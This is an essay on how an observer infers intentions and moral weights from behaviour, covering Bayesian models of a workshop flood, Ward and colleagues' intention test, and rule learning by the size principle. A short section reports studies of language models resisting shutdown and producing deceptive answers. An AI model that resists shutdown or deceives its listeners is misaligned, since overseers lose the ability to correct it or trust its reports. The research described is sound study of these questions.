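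| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 14% |
| Foresight | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.0450 | 13% |
| Ignorance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 73% |

With only one valve, the observer learned nothing from the act. With a harmless alternative available, the same act nearly triples the probability of malice. But its largest effect is to make foresight much less likely, and the probability of ignorance rises by more than that of malice. Passing up the harmless alternative looks damning only if the worker knew that the option they chose did harm.

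Suppose the observer then finds a receipt showing that the worker had carried the goods into the store room that morning. If this rules out ignorance, the probability of malice is about 51% and that of foresight about 49%. Malice has risen from 5%, and it took both the second drain and the receipt to raise it that far. Without the second drain, the receipt would have left malice at 10%.

The even split depends on the assumption that decent workers plan badly enough in a flood to choose the wrong outlet 10% of the time. If that rate is 5%, the probability of malice rises to 68%, and if it is 20%, the probability falls to 35%.

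The result also depends on which kinds of worker the observer considers. Some may know about the goods but not care about them, and would choose either outlet equally often. If we move 0.05 of the prior from foresight to this group, the probabilities after the receipt are 42% for malice, 36% for the worker who cared and 22% for the one who didn't. The harm is then more likely to have been merely foreseen than intended, even though the probability that the worker cared about the goods has fallen.

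### Where more watching does not help

The malicious worker in the trolley model had two aims, either of which was reason enough to turn the valve. His choices in floods that put only the machines or only the goods at stake would reveal both aims, but not which one motivated him when he turned the valve. He may have been thinking only of the machines, while another worker with the same aims was thinking only of the goods, and both might make the same choices in every other flood. Both aims count as intended in the trolley model, so a rule that depends on the worker's actual reason would need other evidence, such as what he said at the time.

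Many serious harms also happen only once. Amin and Singh's method requires observing an agent with the same wishes in many environments, and Skalse and colleagues describe what an observer could learn from unlimited data. After a single emergency, the observer has one act by one frightened person, whose wishes may have changed by the next flood. Watching other workers can improve the observer's prior estimate of how common malice is, but it doesn't establish whether this worker was malicious.

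A worker who knows someone is watching can make the evidence misleading. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes goal privacy among its design aims, which means arranging an environment so that an agent's goal stays hidden. A malicious worker can get some of the same privacy by behaving well on camera and waiting to do harm until a flood that nobody records.

Suppose the malicious worker, when on camera, uses the harmless drain 90% of the time, as the worker with foresight does. An observer who sees a worker use it should then put the probability of malice at about 6%, close to the original 5%. An observer who ignores the camera, and so expects a malicious worker to use that drain only 5% of the time, will put it at 0.4%. More recorded floods would make that observer even surer of the worker's good character, although a malicious worker waiting for the camera to be removed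 would behave the same way.

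## Testing an intention by changing the situation

With enough control over an agent's surroundings, an experimenter could find out nearly everything the agent values. But to apply a rule about intended harm, the learner only needs to know whether one outcome, such as the ruin of the goods, was part of the worker's reason for turning the valve. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention, and a test for it, on this narrower question. In their simplest example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. She wouldn't water them if they were going to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

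### Guaranteeing the outcome

An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made the other action just as good for the agent. If a is the action taken, a′ the alternative and o the outcome, the condition is:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, when o is certain to follow from a′ as well)

Ward and colleagues apply this to a robot surgeon that operates on a brain tumour. The patient will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Suppose that the operation succeeds 10% of the time, and that the robot values the patient's survival at 100 and the act of operating at −1. Operating is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, and withholding surgery is worth 0. If the patient dies during surgery, the robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery already guarantees death and the robot still prefers to operate. Now suppose that in the 10% of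 cases where surgery would work, the patient would also recover without it. Withholding surgery would then be worth 10, which is more than 9, so the robot would no longer operate. This change shows that the robot originally operated with the intention of saving the patient.

The same calculation identifies a harm that serves as a means. Suppose the contract is worth 2 to the worker who ruins his colleague's stock to win it, turning the valve subtracts 0.2, and no machines are at risk. Turning the valve is then worth 1.8 to him. If damp were going to ruin the stock anyway, leaving the valve alone would be worth 2, so he would leave it alone. He therefore intends the ruin. The worker who foresees the ruin but turns the valve to save the machines gets 1.5 from turning it. If the stock were going to be ruined anyway, leaving the valve alone would be worth −0.5 to him, so he would still turn it,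 and the ruin is a side effect.

The full definition guarantees a set of outcomes, each in a set of circumstances, and requires both sets to be as small as possible. It therefore counts both of the malicious worker's aims as intended, as the node-removal test does.

### Where the definitions disagree

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition has two steps. An agent intends to affect a variable, such as the amount of damage, if some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent if the variable were fixed at the value the agent's own action would give it. The agent intends to bring about a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, the value is possible, and no other possible value is better for the agent. The definition correctly identifies survival as the outcome the robot surgeon intends.

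Ward and colleagues object that an agent may be unable to influence the best possible outcome. In their example, an algorithm chooses videos to maximise watching time for a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm gets its best result when the user is asleep, so under the 2018 definition it intends the user to watch only in the one situation where its choice of video makes no difference.

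The same problem can arise with harm. Suppose a spiteful worker can turn a valve to flood the store room and ruin half of his colleague's goods. Ruining half is worth 1 to him, and ruining all of them is worth 2. Whatever he does, there is a 10% chance that the river will burst its banks and ruin everything. Turning the valve subtracts 0.2, so the value of turning it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.9, compared with 0.2 for leaving it alone. If the same damage would happen even without turning the valve, leaving it alone would be worth 1.1, and he would do that instead. The worker therefore intends to affect the damage.

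Under the 2018 definition, he intends total ruin, because that is the best result he thinks possible. If the river stays within its banks and only half the goods are ruined, that loss counts as unintended. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes the river's damage, since guaranteeing the damage on a day when he can't change it makes no difference to his choice. He intends the half he ruined, but not the flood, which he could only hope for. A rule against setting out to ruin a colleague's goods needs Ward and colleagues' result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that, when success is uncertain, it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes as intended, not just the best. That would include the ruined half, but also the river's damage.

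The node-removal test from the trolley model usually agrees with both definitions, but it can differ when a harm is useful only in combination with the act. Suppose the water will drain out of the store room only if it breaks a colleague's wooden partition, and will otherwise run back and flood the machines. If the partition were going to hold, the worker would have no reason to turn the valve, so he intends to break it by the node-removal test. If the partition were going to break anyway, he would still have to turn the valve to get the water out of the workshop, so he does not intend to break it by Ward and colleagues' definition, even though his plan depends on the partition breaking.

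That verdict changes if he could also have opened the valve halfway, releasing a flow too gentle to break the partition. If the partition were certain to break anyway, the gentle flow would have served him just as well, so breaking it now counts as intended. What a person intends therefore depends partly on which alternatives we compare with the act.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this dependence in another form. A philanthropist can pay for five schools and four clinics, pay for two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs 1 to run, so he chooses the first, for a net value of 8. If five schools were guaranteed whatever he did, the second programme would have a net value of 9 and he would switch. He wouldn't switch if four clinics were guaranteed. Comparing his choice with every alternative, as the trolley model does,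 implies that he intends only the schools. If his choice is compared only with doing nothing, the result is that he intends both, which is more plausible. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives, as do Ward and colleagues, but a learner has to guess which ones the person had in mind.

### From definition to experiment

To use the definition directly, an observer would have to know what the agent values and believes. Ward and colleagues use a behavioural test instead. The tester guarantees an outcome by other means and watches whether the agent still does the same thing. If the agent changes its behaviour, the outcome was intended. In the workshop, a foreman could install a pump that keeps the machines dry and see whether the worker still goes to the valve.

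Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent chooses the best action in every altered situation and prefers its original action to an alternative only when the original is strictly better. Real agents meet these conditions only roughly. The test can also attribute intentions to very simple systems. A thermostat, for example, would count as intending to warm a room because it stops heating when a fire has already warmed the room. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) raises a similar doubt about agents that learn which actions lead to reward without learning how the world works. In the philosopher Antony Duff's account of legal intent, a person intends a result only if they act because they believe the act might bring it about, and it is unclear whether such agents have beliefs of this kind.

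Ward and colleagues first applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, would have looked the same in the original levels. But it took the nearby coin instead of running to the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

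Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model since surpassed by newer ones. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user to seek help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple.

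In one odd result, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the added sentence may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful.

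In both explanations, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also drew attention to the danger. A tester could check for this by adding a sentence that names the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request as well, the refusal would not show whether it had intended to teach the user. The paper gives one exchange for each case, with no repetitions or success rates, so these experiments show more about how to apply the test than about how reliable it is.

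### Later tests on language models

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the test into a benchmark of 669 multiple-choice questions. For example, a user says they are struggling to save money, and the model chooses from two helpful replies, one neutral reply and two unhelpful ones. If the model suggests making a budget, it is asked again and told that the user already has one. The model scores a point if it first picks a helpful reply and then switches to the other helpful reply or the neutral one. Other questions test harmless replies in the same way.

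| Model | Harmless, no examples | Helpful, no examples | Harmless, two examples | Helpful, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19% | 16% | 87% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 85% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B | 41% | 35% | 92% | 86% |

Guessing would score 16%, since two of the five replies earn the point at each step, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to guessing when it had no examples. Its score rose sharply when the prompt included two worked examples, but those examples showed the pattern of answers that earns the point. They probably taught the model how to answer this kind of question rather than giving it good intentions, so a low score can come from confusion as well as from a lack of intention.

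A second set of 915 scenarios tested whether models would do something slightly unethical to reach a goal, such as spreading rumours about a manager whose job the user wants. A model counted as intending this if it chose the rumours when the manager's job was the only suitable one, and an innocent action when it wasn't. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average, 0.38, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Ward, Yang and colleagues conclude that no model consistently had such intentions. They add that the score mixes a model's ability to see how the unethical action would serve the goal with its willingness to take that action.

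GPT-4 wrote the questions for both sets, which may have favoured GPT-4, and all the models predate 2025. More recent work has changed other parts of the situation. In a test environment from Palisade Research, language models sometimes interfere with an attempt to shut them down, which looks like self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over its task, and it stopped resisting. They concluded that the model had been trying to finish the task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that resistance depended on how clear and strong the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt.

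Clarifying the instruction is a different test, though, because it doesn't guarantee the suspected outcome. A model that valued its own survival but obeyed clear orders would also have stopped resisting. A tester following Ward and colleagues would instead promise that another system would finish the task after the shutdown. A model that still resisted would need a reason other than getting the task finished.

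*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) comes closer to the original idea. A model that denies having traded on inside information may do so to keep its gains, or it may produce false answers whether or not it gains from them. One can test this by checking whether it also gives false answers when it has nothing to gain. In experiments on two families of models, Shkolnikov found that deceptive-looking answers could arise without a deceptive mechanism, but also that a model's preference for misleading the listener could depend on what the listener knew. That dependence is evidence that misleading the listener was part of the reason for the answer, although the aim may still have come from the prompt or the training data.

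### What a learner can do without staging anything

A learner who only watches people can't install pumps or spoil goods, but circumstances vary without intervention. In some floods, damp has already ruined everything in the store room, so turning the valve no longer affects whether the goods are lost. The table gives the probability that each worker turns the valve in the almost empty workshop from earlier, where doing so saves machinery worth 0.5. β is 2, and the malicious worker and the one with foresight are assumed to know the state of the goods.

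| Worker | Goods intact | Goods already ruined |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Foresight | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Ignorance | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When the goods are already lost, the malicious worker turns the valve less often, the worker who regrets the loss turns it much more often, and the ignorant worker doesn't change. A worker who knows about the goods but doesn't care wouldn't change either, so the learner would still need evidence of what he had seen to distinguish him from the ignorant worker. An empty store room would work as well as one full of spoiled goods, since the valve can't ruin anything in either case. The two situations would produce different results only where the harm interacts with the act, as it did with the partition.

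A standard statistical test of this comparison would need around 40 floods of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the malicious worker's drop from 0.95 to 0.73. The change in the worker with foresight is so large that four or five of each might be enough. Pooling floods from different workers would provide more data, but a few malicious workers could have too little effect on the average to be detected.

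Natural variation can also mislead the learner. When the flood is severe, the goods are more likely to be ruined already, and the workers also have a stronger reason to turn the valve. The learner should look for differences unrelated to the flood, such as a delivery timetable that leaves the store room empty on Mondays. This difference is useful only if the workers know the timetable.

Ward and colleagues' test assumes that the tester and the agent share a picture of what causes what, and more observations don't remove this limit. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis would have stayed at home if his uncle had been certain to die anyway, so a tester whose model treats the uncle and the pedestrian as one person might wrongly conclude that Louis meant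 to run the pedestrian down.

When the demonstrators are human, the learner can start with a reasonable idea of what people usually want, which helps it infer what they believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about animals, whose drives we know well enough to infer their beliefs from their actions. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

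One advantage of natural variation over an experiment is that nobody has staged it. A worker who suspects that the foreman has spoiled the goods to test him may behave better than usual. He has no such reason to suspect a delivery timetable, although he may still behave differently if he knows that someone is recording him.

Intention is hardest to test when the only evidence is a single past act. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method for artificial agents. If one recorded episode gives too little evidence of intention, the investigator generates similar scenarios, sees what the agent's policy does in them, and averages the results. A person has no policy to rerun, so the learner can run only its own model of the person. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does something like this with a model trained on agents' movements. Changing the model's estimate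 of an agent's beliefs, so that the agent's destination appeared closed, lowered the predicted probability of that destination by an average of 0.024 for agents the model hadn't seen before. This shows that the model's predictions depend on the beliefs it infers, but those beliefs may still be wrong. Likewise, if the learner's model of the worker is wrong, rerunning the flood in that model will repeat the mistake.

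## Learning how much other people's welfare counts

The learner has to infer what a worker meant to do and also find out what the people it watches consider right. This includes how they weigh one person's welfare against another's, such as whether a worker should accept a loss to spare a colleague's goods, and whether it matters that the colleague is his brother. Children have to learn this too, since some societies treat favouring relatives as corruption and others as a duty. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a model of how someone could learn these trade-offs by watching other people's choices.

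### From principles to people

The model begins with an agent who cares only about its own welfare. A moral theory adds everyone else's:

U = (1 − γ) × the agent's own welfare + γ × [the sum over all other people of α × that person's welfare]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about others. At γ = 0 the agent is completely selfish. Each other person has their own α, which measures how much the agent cares about that person in particular. The softmax rule then turns the resulting utilities into choices.

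The model derives α from weights on six principles, each covering a kind of relationship, because an agent who learned a separate α for every person wouldn't know how to treat a stranger. The last column gives invented weights for a worker whose in-group is his workshop.

| Principle | Whom it covers | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The agent | 0.50 |
| Kin | Relatives | 0.20 |
| In-group | Members of the agent's own group | 0.10 |
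| All people | Everyone except the agent | 0.05 |
| Direct reciprocity | Particular people with whom the agent exchanges help | 0.10 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends | 0.05 |

The weight on self fixes γ, which is 1 minus that weight. For anyone else, the agent adds up the weights of all the principles that apply:

α = φ + the sum of the weights of the principles that cover this person

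Here φ stands for feelings about the person that the principles don't explain, and is 0 in this example. A brother who works in the same workshop gets 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. A colleague who swaps favours with the worker gets 0.25, any other colleague 0.15 and a stranger 0.05. Since γ is 0.5, the worker would give up one unit of his own welfare to prevent a loss of about 3 units to his brother, 7 to an ordinary colleague or 20 to a stranger. If someone new joins the workshop, these weights already determine how much that person's losses count.

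### Learning about strangers from a group norm

The learner infers the weights from the choices it observes. Principles make this easier by reducing the number of values to learn. With 20 people, there are 380 values of α, one for each person's concern for each other person, but only 120 weights on principles. The learner observes who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but it has to infer from behaviour who exchanges help with whom, using a prior under which such ties are rare.

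The model also assumes that members of a group resemble each other. It draws each person's weights from a normal distribution centred on a group norm, then rescales them so that they are positive and add up to 1. The learner doesn't know the norm beforehand, so it infers the norm and the individual weights together:

P(weights, norm | choices) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights | norm) × P(norm)

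This is called hierarchical inference because evidence about individuals changes the learner's view of the group, which changes what the learner expects of other individuals.

In a simplified example with one weight, a learner expects the workshop's norm for the in-group weight to be about 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and expects individual workers to vary around the norm with a standard deviation of 0.05. It then learns the weights of four workers exactly, and they average 0.36. Its estimate of the norm rises to 0.35, and so does its best guess for a fifth worker it has never seen. The standard deviation of that guess falls from 0.11 to 0.06.

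The method can also mislead the learner about people who differ from their group. Suppose the fifth worker's first few choices suggest a weight of 0.10, but the evidence is noisy (standard deviation 0.10). The learner will estimate his weight at 0.29, whereas it would have estimated 0.14 without the other four workers. If he really does care less about his colleagues than the others do, the learner will need many more observations to detect it.

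The learner should rely less on the group when its members differ more. If the standard deviation between workers were 0.20, the same four workers would raise the guess for the fifth only to 0.28, and the guess would remain very uncertain. A learner could also infer this variation, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fixed it at the same level for every group in their simulations.

### What the simulated learner got right and wrong

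The simulated society had 20 agents in two groups of 10, and each agent had one relative. In some decisions, an agent could do nothing or give up something to provide a larger benefit to someone else. In others, it had to choose which of two other agents would receive a benefit, and it lost nothing either way. The amounts were random, so the learner never saw the same decision twice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues examined what the learner had inferred after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 decisions. Its relative and members of its own group made most of these decisions, as they would for a child.

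The learner soon estimated the weights of its relative and the rest of its group well, and it quickly identified who belonged to the cooperative community. It was slower to find the pairs who exchanged help, and made more mistakes about them, because there were few such pairs. Its estimates of the other group's weights remained very uncertain because it rarely saw that group's choices.

That last weakness comes partly from treating the groups separately. The two groups had similar values, so a learner that assumed a single norm for everyone would probably have done better here. But that assumption would be wrong for any society in which the groups differ.

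The simulation shows that the inference can succeed when the learner's assumptions are true. The agents chose by the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, and they chose fairly reliably. At the simulation's β of 5, the worker in the table would choose an ordinary colleague over a stranger with a probability of 0.92 when deciding which of them should get 10 units of welfare. Even the smallest run had 500 decisions, or 25 per agent on average, which is a lot of moral choices for a child to witness with the stakes fully visible. The study had no human participants.

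With real conduct, several explanations could also fit the same acts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a person who is kind to a few members of another group. He may be impartial, or he may strongly favour his own group and happen to have a few friends outside it. A learner could tell which is true by watching how he treats outsiders he doesn't know.

### How the learner sets its own values

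Knowing what other people value doesn't tell the learner what to value itself. The model gives it two ways to decide. The first, external alignment, is to move towards the values of people it cares about:

score of a set of weights = −[the sum over other people of α × the squared difference between these weights and that person's weights]

A child may begin with an attachment to one caregiver, which gives that person a high φ. The child adopts weights close to the caregiver's. If the caregiver puts a high weight on the in-group, the child comes to care about the rest of the group and takes on some of their values. In the simulations, strongly attached learners ended up with nearly the same weights as their caregivers, while weakly attached ones ended up closer to their group's average. Learners who were also attached to an impartial moral exemplar became more impartial, though a demagogue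 could have the opposite influence.

Internal alignment can produce values that nobody already holds, because it adjusts the learner's principles to fit its feelings about particular people, while external alignment can only mix existing values. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, a runaway slave, although Jim's welfare counts for little under the principles Huck grew up with. Huck can reconcile his principles with his feelings by putting more weight on a principle that covers Jim, such as concern for all people, which also raises the weight he gives to many people he has never met. He could also resolve the conflict by caring less about Jim or by treating him as an exception, which would not change the weight he gives to anyone else.

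Simulated societies that began by favouring relatives and their own group became impartial over generations if enough agents formed attachments to outsiders. When 25% of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, impartial principles predominated after three generations. At 15% the shift took many generations, and at 5% values changed very little. When agents instead became attached to people they often met, who mostly belonged to their own group, impartial values took around ten generations to overtake the others even at 25%. Without internal alignment, attachments hardly changed the society's values. A society that was already impartial stayed so when its members formed attachments within their own groups, since its principles already gave those people weight. Hatred of a particular person could still make an individual learner's values narrower. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues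 connect these results with real changes, such as the quick shift in attitudes to same-sex marriage, but they didn't fit the model to historical data.

### Judgments about self-driving cars

A year later, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) ran the first large test of the approach on human answers in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

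The model replaces relationships with features of the people at risk, such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. Each respondent puts a weight on each feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the feature weights of everyone saved. The respondent then chooses between swerving and staying on course by the softmax rule.

As before, each person's weights vary around a group norm. This version also learns which weights are correlated. If people in a country who care a lot about infants also care a lot about pregnant women, the learner can infer one weight from the other.

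Kim and colleagues took 10,000 respondents who had each judged 13 dilemmas, 130,000 decisions in all. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to everyone's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The full model predicted better than three simpler ones:

- One gave a weight to each type of character, with no shared features, groups or individual differences.
- Another used shared features but gave everyone the same weights. It did better than the version without features.
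- The last gave each person their own weights but no group norm. Its accuracy didn't improve as the sample grew, because each person's answers told it nothing about anyone else.

So the group norm helped to predict real people's answers, which the simulation could not have shown.

In a separate analysis of 1,727 Americans, respondents answered faster when the model was more certain of their choice. Kim and colleagues suggest that a learner could use such delays to infer that a wrong choice made after long thought was more likely a mistake than a sign of bad values. This might help separate accidents from bad aims, but only for some accidents. A worker who is wrongly sure that the store room is empty will turn the valve without hesitating.

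Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, adapted the model to a German study in which participants drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose between two lanes with people standing in both. The adapted model predicted 82% of their choices, where guessing would get 50%. She chose this dataset partly because the Moral Machine resembles a game, and some visitors may not have taken it seriously. Sivill also questions the use of normal distributions, which treat people far from the group norm as very rare. This assumption pulled the estimate for the unusual fifth worker so strongly towards his colleagues.

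A model can also predict people's choices accurately without showing what they ought to choose. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this objection to Kim and colleagues' work and warns that a car designed around a region's preferences would have that region's biases built in.

### The same effects get the same score

A more basic limit is that these models can't represent intention-sensitive rules. Both score an act by whose welfare it affects and how much, so two acts with the same effects get the same score whatever the agent intended. Throwing the switch gets the same value on the side track and on the loop track, whatever weights a person has, so the models can't explain why people judge it less permissible on the loop. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), which also used the Moral Machine data, similarly points out that people are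 much more willing to switch a trolley onto someone than to push someone in front of it, so a model of moral judgement has to weigh prohibitions as well as outcomes.

The vehicle dilemmas could not have revealed this limit, at least for the distinction between means and side effects. In the example with the passengers and the pedestrians, neither group's death is a means of saving the other, and respondents know exactly what each option will do.

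An intention-sensitive rule may lead a learner of this kind to a false conclusion about what people care about. Suppose that turning a valve during a flood saves a workshop's machines but ruins some cloth. The workshop allows this when the ruin is a side effect, but forbids it when the cloth is needed to soak up the water. The stakes are always the same, and the two kinds of flood are equally common. Workers turn the valve in 95% of floods of the first kind and 5% of the second. The learner treats every flood as the same trade, which workers accept half the time, so its best prediction is 50% for both kinds. It therefore infers that the workers find the machines and the cloth equally important and can hardly decide between them, although they are following a firm rule.

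Accidents mislead the learner in another way. The model calculates an act's value from its real chances of causing each outcome and doesn't separately represent what the agent believed. In the almost empty workshop from earlier, the learner will therefore treat the worker's act as strong evidence of indifference, about 15 to 1, even though he acted in ignorance because he hadn't looked behind a door. If the learner also cares about this worker, external alignment will then make it a little more indifferent to other people's goods.

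Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recognise that their theory covers only part of morality. They name rules of the form "do not intend X" as a possible extension, and an appendix shows where such rules would fit:

own utility = own welfare − δ × D(action)

D measures how far the action breaks a rule that the agent accepts, and δ is how much the agent minds breaking it. Because an observer can infer intentions from actions, D could include a ban on intended harm. In the trolley example, throwing the switch was 8 units better than doing nothing. If using the man as a means carries a penalty of more than 8 units, the agent will throw the switch in the side-track case but not in the loop case. If the agent cares about someone else's utility, it will also give some weight to the rules that person minds breaking.

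This extension would let the model represent the workshop's rule about the cloth, but it raises two difficulties. First, an observer often can't tell from an act which intention lay behind it, so a learner would have to average D over the intentions it considers possible. Second, the agent's own decision-making could become circular. The test in the trolley model identifies an agent's intentions from the policy that is best for it, but with this penalty the best policy depends on those intentions. One way to avoid this is to work out the intention behind each option without the penalty, then subtract it.

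The extended formula also takes the rule as given. The weights represent how much people matter and δ represents how much the rule matters, but the learner still needs the rule itself, D, including whether it covers only intended harm or also side effects and accidents. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point to separate research on how people learn prohibitions from examples of violations.

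## Learning from examples whether a rule covers accidents

A learner can get evidence about which intentions a rule forbids from sample violations, which are actions that someone tells the learner are against the rule. For example, an apprentice might hear the foreman say that a worker broke the workshop's rule by flooding the store room.

An example in which the worker flooded the room on purpose fits both a rule against deliberate damage and a rule against all damage, including accidents. People seldom spell out what a rule doesn't cover. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, in which explicit moral instruction was rare and usually amounted to "no!" or "don't!". Yet people come to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, and doing harm from letting it happen.

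Mikhail and other nativists conclude that people are born with a moral faculty that lets them acquire these distinctions. Other researchers trace the distinctions to emotion. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues instead that a child could infer them from a few ambiguous examples, using the same statistical reasoning that helps children learn words.

### The size principle

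Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, explains the reasoning with a word-learning study by Xu and Tenenbaum. Three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word for one Dalmatian applied it to dogs in general. When they heard it for three Dalmatians, they applied it only to Dalmatians. Three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

This preference for the narrowest hypothesis that covers the examples is called the size principle. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, illustrate it with an example from the 2016 paper. Someone rolls a die that has either 4 or 10 sides and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. Each roll has a probability of 1/4 with the 4-sided die and 1/10 with the 10-sided one. Over eight rolls, the evidence favours the 4-sided die by a factor of 2.5 to the power of 8, or about 1,500.

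For a rule that covers all the examples, the formula is:

P(examples | rule) = (1 ÷ size of the rule)ⁿ

Here n is the number of examples, and the size of a rule is the number of cases it covers. A rule that doesn't cover every example gets a probability of zero.

Suppose a colleague's goods can be ruined in 12 equally common ways in the workshop, 4 of them intended by the worker and 8 unintended. A narrow rule forbids only the 4 intentional cases, while a wide rule forbids all 12. If the foreman points to an intentional case as an example of a violation, the probability of that example is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the wide one, so it favours the narrow rule 3 to 1. Three such examples favour it 27 to 1.

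The 8 unintended cases can include both side effects and accidents. May makes this point about nested rules in his 2023 *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, a book in which Nichols develops the theory further. As May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains, making a classmate cry to create a diversion is one of the cases covered by a broader rule, which also forbids setting off a fire alarm and making her cry as a side effect. If 4 of the unintended cases are side effects and 4 are accidents, a learner who starts with no preference among three rules would reach these probabilities:

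| Violations the foreman points out | Rule covers intended ruin only | Rule also covers side effects | Rule covers accidents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One intended | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Three intended | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Two intended, one side effect | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| Two intended, one accident | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A single accident on the foreman's list shows that the rule covers accidents. Evidence that the rule excludes accidents builds up more slowly, because it comes from accidents that could have been on the list but weren't.

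This inference depends on how the foreman chooses his examples. Partington and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume that the examples are a random sample of everything the rule forbids. But a foreman who enforces the wide rule may mention deliberate damage more often because it angers him. If he is four times as likely to mention an intentional case as an unintended one, two thirds of his examples will be intentional even though the rule covers accidents. Each intentional example then favours the narrow rule by only 1.5 to 1, and three favour it by about 3.4 to 1, not the 27 to 1 that a learner unaware of his habit would calculate.

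### How people generalise from violations

Nichols and colleagues tested the theory by teaching people unfamiliar rules through sample violations. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog commentary on the paper, when the examples showed people causing an outcome, participants judged that other acts causing outcomes of the same sort also broke the rule. They judged that failing to prevent an outcome broke the rule only if the examples had included such failures.

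Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, call a rule act-based if it forbids intentionally producing an outcome but permits allowing it. A consequence-based rule forbids both. They report that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred an act-based rule from just one example of an intentional violation.

People can intend harm that they only allow, and they can produce harm by accident. A worker who sees water running towards the store room may leave the door open because he wants his rival's goods ruined. Another may knock the valve with his elbow and flood the room. Someone who floods the room deliberately both produces and intends the ruin, so a learner who has seen only that example can't tell whether the rule depends on the act, the aim or both. The size principle favours a rule that requires both, since that rule covers the fewest cases.

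Learning so much from one example is surprising. In the workshop, a learner with no prior preference would be only 75% sure of the narrow rule after a single intentional violation. People allow far more things than they bring about, so a consequence-based rule may be much more than three times the size of an act-based one. Participants may also have expected an act-based rule before they saw any example.

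Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly in their 2023 paper by varying the size of the narrow rule. The rules in this study differed in whom they applied to, not in what the person intended. The researchers showed 480 adults an island of about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then saw a video that labelled four ribbon wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule, and decided whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The table compares their answers with those of a Bayesian learner that gives both rules the same prior.

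| Share of islanders in the group with the violations | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Prediction for the Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | Under 1% |
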